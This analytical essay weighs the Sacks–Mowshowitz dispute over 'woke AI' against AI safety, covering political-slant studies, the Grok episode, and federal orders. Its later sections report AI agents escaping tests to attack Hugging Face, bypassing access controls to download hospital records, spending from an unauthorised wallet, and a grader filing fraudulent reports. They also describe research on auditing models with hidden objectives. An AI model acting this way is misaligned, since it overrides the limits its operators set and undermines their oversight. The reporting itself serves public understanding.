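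It also weakens the displacement objection. The plan told agencies to avoid ideologically biased models and also proposed research on controlling AI, so attention to bias didn't exclude attention to control. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the safety measures was that many lacked "teeth". Harlan Stewart, whose reaction he quoted approvingly, made the point by comparing the plan with the Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines, in which the government took a problem seriously and acted with far more urgency.

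### The executive order and "Biden in reverse"

Mowshowitz disliked the name of the order on "woke AI", but he found its core language "pretty reasonable", as did Mackenzie Arnold, a legal commentator he quoted. Mowshowitz liked that the order applied only to federal purchasing and that it told agencies to avoid models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology, which is easier to comply with than a duty to achieve fairness. He thought the option of disclosure made compliance "really easy". He joked that the truth-seeking provision looked more like a reason to avoid o3, an OpenAI model he considered a liar, than anything ideological.

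He predicted that the order would not change what the government bought. That has held up fairly well, since there is no well-known case of a vendor losing business for being woke under the new contract terms.

Mowshowitz warned about how officials might interpret the order. He thought the plan's demand for unbiased systems risked "being the same thing Biden did only in reverse", with each party requiring its own idea of neutrality and developers unable to satisfy both. Because the order lists "transgenderism" as part of DEI, one commentator asked what a truthful answer about the subject would be. Arnold replied that stretching truthfulness that far would be a major overreach, and Mowshowitz wrote that people should start to worry if officials made such arguments. The budget office's later guidance used milder wording and moved away from such a broad interpretation.

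Congressional Democrats were much harsher, calling the order and the policies on neutrality "counterproductive to responsible AI development and use, and potentially dangerous" in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced. They said they supported models trained on facts and science, but argued that a "fixation on 'anti-woke' inputs is definitionally not neutral". In their view, the message to developers was to "align with Trump's ideology or pay the price".

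Mowshowitz thought it "highly reasonable" to worry that this was the intention. He and the Democrats differed mostly because he judged the order by what its text required, while they judged it by the signal it sent. A company that wants federal contracts may well respond to that signal whatever the text says. The Democrats also objected to the lack of federal safety rules and to the pressure on state laws. He shared that concern but didn't think the plan was its main source. The Democrats even mentioned AGI, which the plan had not.

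Mowshowitz called the proposals "pretty good" but did not endorse the administration's approach to AI, and he may have come to think that he had been too kind. In a comment under the review, apparently his, he wrote that he should have stressed more that the rhetoric and the administration's "overall policy path" were "terrible", partly because everyone else's response had been so positive. A reader who addressed him as "Zvi" disagreed, arguing that plenty of people already commented on Trump's rhetoric and that he was more useful when he kept to specifics, such as how agencies should carry out the plan.

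### Government abuse and his later reply to Sacks

Mowshowitz takes part of Sacks's fear seriously. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove two limits from an existing contract, one on mass domestic surveillance and one on weapons that kill without a human decision. In *Anthropic and the Department of War*, Mowshowitz (2026) defended the limits. He warned in a heading that the Pentagon's most extreme demands "Could End The Republic", and pointed out that governments of both parties had broken the public's trust on surveillance.

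He also connected this danger with alignment. A human can refuse or report an illegal order, and he argued that nobody should want an AI that always obeys. In another heading, he warned that trying to build one risks "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in many others. If so, a government that trained an AI to follow any order might get one that was less reliable even for the government.

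Mowshowitz still ranks the dangers differently from Sacks. In November 2025 he wrote that if AI could do most AI research and rival companies or countries refused to cooperate, he expected that either the AIs would end up in charge, one faction would, or a conflict would break out. He thought the first was the most likely. Sacks's fear resembles the second, so the two disagree partly about probability. The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* describes a 2026 interview in which Mowshowitz was still discussing the choice between one dominant AI and many competing ones.

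Mowshowitz answered Sacks directly in May 2026, but about a different remark. Sacks had said on *All-In* that people were treating AI "like some existential threat", and that he didn't think it was one "as long as everyone does what they're supposed to do". Mowshowitz replied that everyone basically never does what they are supposed to do, and called the remark an unintentional admission. He acknowledged that the remark doesn't strictly imply disaster if people fail to act. Sacks was also talking about using AI tools to strengthen digital security, so he may have been conceding only a serious risk of cyberattacks, not a risk of machines escaping human control.

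## The points in dispute and the evidence on each

Sacks and Mowshowitz disagree partly about values, but much of their dispute is about factual questions that researchers and journalists have since investigated. The easiest of these to measure is how far AI models lean politically.

### Political slant and its causes

Researchers measure slant in two main ways. They check whether a model helps both sides of an argument equally, or they show its answers to people and ask which way the answers lean. The two methods give quite different impressions.

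Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is an example of the first method. The company gave models 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political sides, on 150 topics mostly from American politics. A model lost marks if, for example, it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and only bullet points for the other. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

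One of the Claude models also did the marking. GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time when it marked a sample of the same answers, so favouritism probably isn't a big problem. The set-up is more of a concern, because Anthropic gave Claude standing instructions to be even-handed but gave GPT-5 and Gemini no standing instructions. AI companies also had a commercial reason to publish good results. Fortune (2025) described bias complaints as a business risk under the new federal purchasing rules. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that OpenAI had announced a month earlier that GPT-5 was less biased than its previous models.

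Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College used the second method. They asked 24 models questions on 30 political topics and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers without knowing which model had written them. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Both groups saw Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, people thought nearly every model's answer leaned left, according to Stanford's business school.

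A model can do well on Anthropic's test and badly on this one. It might write equally good essays for and against gun control on request, but give mostly arguments for gun control when a user asks an open question about the issue.

Readers might also mistake an unwelcome fact for slant. The researchers doubted that this explained their result, because most of their topics involve trade-offs between values that facts can't resolve, and because many Democrats saw the slant too. The first reason is also a problem for Mowshowitz's suggestion that "base reality" is partly responsible for the slant. Text from the internet is the more likely source.

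There is little evidence that developers make their models lean left on purpose. The 24 models came from eight companies, many of them rivals, so a shared cause such as training text is more plausible than eight separate decisions. The later stages of training seem to add to the lean, since fine-tuned models are generally more liberal than the raw models they are built on. Companies may be rewarding politeness or caution in those stages and producing a political slant as a by-product.

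Companies could settle much of this by publishing the instructions they give to the people and models that rate answers, along with measurements of slant before and after training on those ratings. They would also need an agreed way to measure slant. Hall complained in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration's policy did not yet explain how to define or measure ideological bias.

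Slant is a danger of the kind Sacks describes only if it changes what people think. Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task people gave opinions on little-known policies, and in the other they played a mayor dividing money among public services. After a few messages, members of both parties tended to move towards the chatbot's side, even when it opposed their own.

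That supports Sacks's claim that whoever controls a model can influence its users. It is weaker evidence about the models people normally use, because the hidden instructions made the chatbot strongly partisan and few people have firm views on obscure policies. The researchers also measured opinions right after the conversation, and the effect may fade.

### Grok in July 2025

Mowshowitz thinks it is very hard to push a model away from its usual politics without causing havoc, and cites Grok as his example. In early July 2025 xAI rewrote the instructions for Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, after Musk complained that it relied too much on mainstream media. xAI now instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could substantiate. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".

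xAI deleted posts and apologised a few days later. It blamed a separate change, live for about 16 hours, which had brought back old instructions to match the tone of users' posts and not to worry about offending the politically correct. If that account is right, Grok was partly copying extremists on X.

The episode shows that a few lines of instructions can change a model's behavior far more than a developer intended, but it doesn't show that moving a model to the right must make it malfunction. By November Grok 4 was scoring 96% on Anthropic's test, and in at least one other test it leaned right while its rivals leaned left. Hall and his colleagues also found that telling a model to be neutral reduced the slant people saw, though partly because its answers became more ambivalent. Mowshowitz's warning therefore looks too strong as a general rule, but it is a good argument for testing such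 changes before millions of people see them.

### Loss of control after the 2026 disclosures

When Sacks dismissed loss of control in 2025, the evidence for it came largely from staged tests, such as the blackmail study he called contrived. In 2026, developers disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, had interfered with real computer systems.

In the best-known case, in July, several models that OpenAI was testing hacked their way out and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Anthropic then admitted similar incidents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, both companies largely blamed small operational mistakes that had given the agents internet access, along with tasks so difficult that the agents cheated.

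OpenAI set up a public page for such cases, which listed 19 by mid-October. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most had happened in May or June, and that the company had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. In one case, which OpenAI marked as critical, a government website blocked an internal model's request for data it was seeking for a research task. The model got round the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed records. Its written reasoning contained repeated questions about whether this was ethical.

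In another case, on 26 June, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not given it, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI found out in September.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, has suggested that agents might behave like this because training rewards cheating that goes unnoticed. An automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The hospital case fits this explanation reasonably well, because the grader marked some of the model's responses correct and did not consistently flag the behaviour. In OpenAI's most recent case, on 6 October, a grader itself misbehaved by trying to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

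Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder behaviour. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents. It then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

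These cases meet half of the definition of loss of control. The agents acted against the wishes of the people running them, but those people could still correct them once they noticed. OpenAI changed its grading, and both companies removed internet access during evaluations. The long delays in noticing are more troubling, because nobody can correct behaviour they haven't noticed. Cutting off the internet also may not remove the agents' tendency to misbehave, even though it removes the opportunity.

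These incidents fall far short of the catastrophe Mowshowitz fears. The agents were trying to finish tasks people had given them, and the damage was small. The wallet case is a tiny example of instrumental convergence, since the model took money because it was useful for something else. But a superintelligence would need far greater abilities to wipe out humanity, and it would have to resist people actively trying to stop it.

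The disclosures weaken Sacks's 2025 argument that the evidence was going against loss of control. They also make it harder to call such behaviour an artefact of contrived tests, because the websites involved were real even though the tests were artificial.

Nineteen cases are hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the agents attempted. If developers published the rate of incidents for each new model, measured the same way, outsiders could tell whether the problem was growing or companies were just looking harder for it. A case in which staff tried to stop an agent and failed would be much stronger evidence for Mowshowitz's view.

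Outsiders depend on the companies for this information. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. Fortune also reported that the written reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour, which may make future cases harder to find.

### What the administration did on each front

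The administration acted persistently on political bias, following its 2025 order with contract terms, a court challenge to Colorado's law and a proposed FTC policy. It did less about the safety of frontier models and acted more erratically there.

The Action Plan assigned the security tests of frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Frazier (2025), in *What Comes Next in AI Regulation?*, doubted that the agencies had the staff for all the work the plan gave them. Companies voluntarily shared advanced models with CAISI, but its experts did not necessarily have access to the classified information needed to assess some threats.

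The White House became more active in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company limited its release. Officials drafted an order under which developers could voluntarily give national security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the order. Trump had invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May but postponed it that day after calls from Sacks, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*.

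Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is the official text. It works in three steps:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
- The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
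- Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners.

All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. Some industry officials had wanted to shorten the original 90 days to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), so 30 days was a compromise. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that officials finished the testing framework in August but still had not published it in September.

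The order takes real action against hacking, which is a serious danger, but contains nothing about loss of control or alignment. Its section on crime directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and does not mention agents that break in without anyone telling them to. OpenAI's agents did roughly that at Hugging Face a few weeks later.

### "Woke" as a charge against Anthropic

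The clearest official use of "woke" against a safety-focused company came in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump told agencies to stop using its products and called it a "radical left, woke company", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk and complained of the "ideological whims of Big Tech", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

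The dispute was about what the Pentagon could do with Claude, and had little to do with whether Claude gave progressive answers. "Woke" had come to describe a company that said no to the government. One of the limits on Claude's use even protected Americans from mass surveillance by AI, the danger Sacks ranks first.

Courts have disagreed about the "supply chain risk" label Hegseth imposed on Anthropic. In August a federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

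### Testing the displacement objection

The claim that concern about woke AI displaced concern about catastrophe implies that officials would have done more about catastrophic risks over the past two years if they had worried less about bias. That can't be tested directly, but the events of 2026 allow a rough test.

Between April and June the administration joined the Colorado suit and wrote strict neutrality terms for the Energy Department, and it also issued its most substantial order on frontier models. This timing suggests that bias and safety don't simply compete for the administration's attention. Mythos seems to have prompted the work on safety, and the campaign against bias didn't prevent it.

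None of the reported reasons for halting the May draft concerned political bias in models either. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation".

The opposition to the draft came mostly from investors and technology executives, not from the cultural right. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other Trump loyalists had just signed a letter urging the president to test and approve powerful models before their release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, 79% wanted the government to test models before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block any that threatened national security. The institute campaigns on existential risk, which is a reason for some caution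 about its poll, but the margins are large.

Commercial interest alone doesn't predict who opposed testing. Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies build advanced models, but so do OpenAI and Anthropic, which supported the draft. Distrust of regulation and fear of losing to China explain more of the opposition, but they are hard to separate because Trump gave them together as one reason.

In *The US's Action Plan to "Prevent Woke AI"* (2025), Giacomo Figà-Talamanca argued that the concern about woke AI was a pretext for removing safeguards and speeding up development. That would explain why the administration attacked state laws on discrimination, but not why it gave its vendors new duties on neutrality or why the FTC proposed to police ideological distortion in private products.

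The displacement objection still has some merit. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House said in a social media post that it was not overseeing AI models because such "overreach" would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Sacks reportedly warned Trump that voluntary vetting could act as a licensing system and that a future administration might make it compulsory. This resembles his older argument that safety rules give officials a means of political control. In both cases, fear of government control over AI became a reason to avoid safety testing.

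The political framing probably made the administration more reluctant to regulate frontier models, but there is no good evidence that it was the main cause. Private notes from the discussions before 21 May would be the best evidence of how much it mattered.

### Whether the two concerns need the same tools

The objection also assumes that work on political bias does little for safety. That is true of some of this work, such as surveys of how Americans rate a chatbot's answers, which won't show whether an agent would break into a website.

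The overlap is much larger when someone has hidden a political aim in a model. Such a model could answer ordinary questions fairly and promote that aim only in certain situations. Paired prompts might not detect it, just as they might not detect a model that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards. In both cases, an investigator has to find out what the model learned in training.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. Three found the hidden objective, using methods that included examining the model's internal workings and searching its training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, failed. The same methods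 could in principle uncover a hidden loyalty to a party or government, though one experiment with four teams is limited evidence.

The appeals court's ruling on Anthropic shows that officials already worry about hidden behaviour. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security functions. An auditor could look for that kind of tampering using the tools that safety researchers want for other reasons.

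The rules on woke AI don't make such audits easy. They limit agencies' demands for model weights, which protects trade secrets but leaves most agencies in much the same position as the team that failed.
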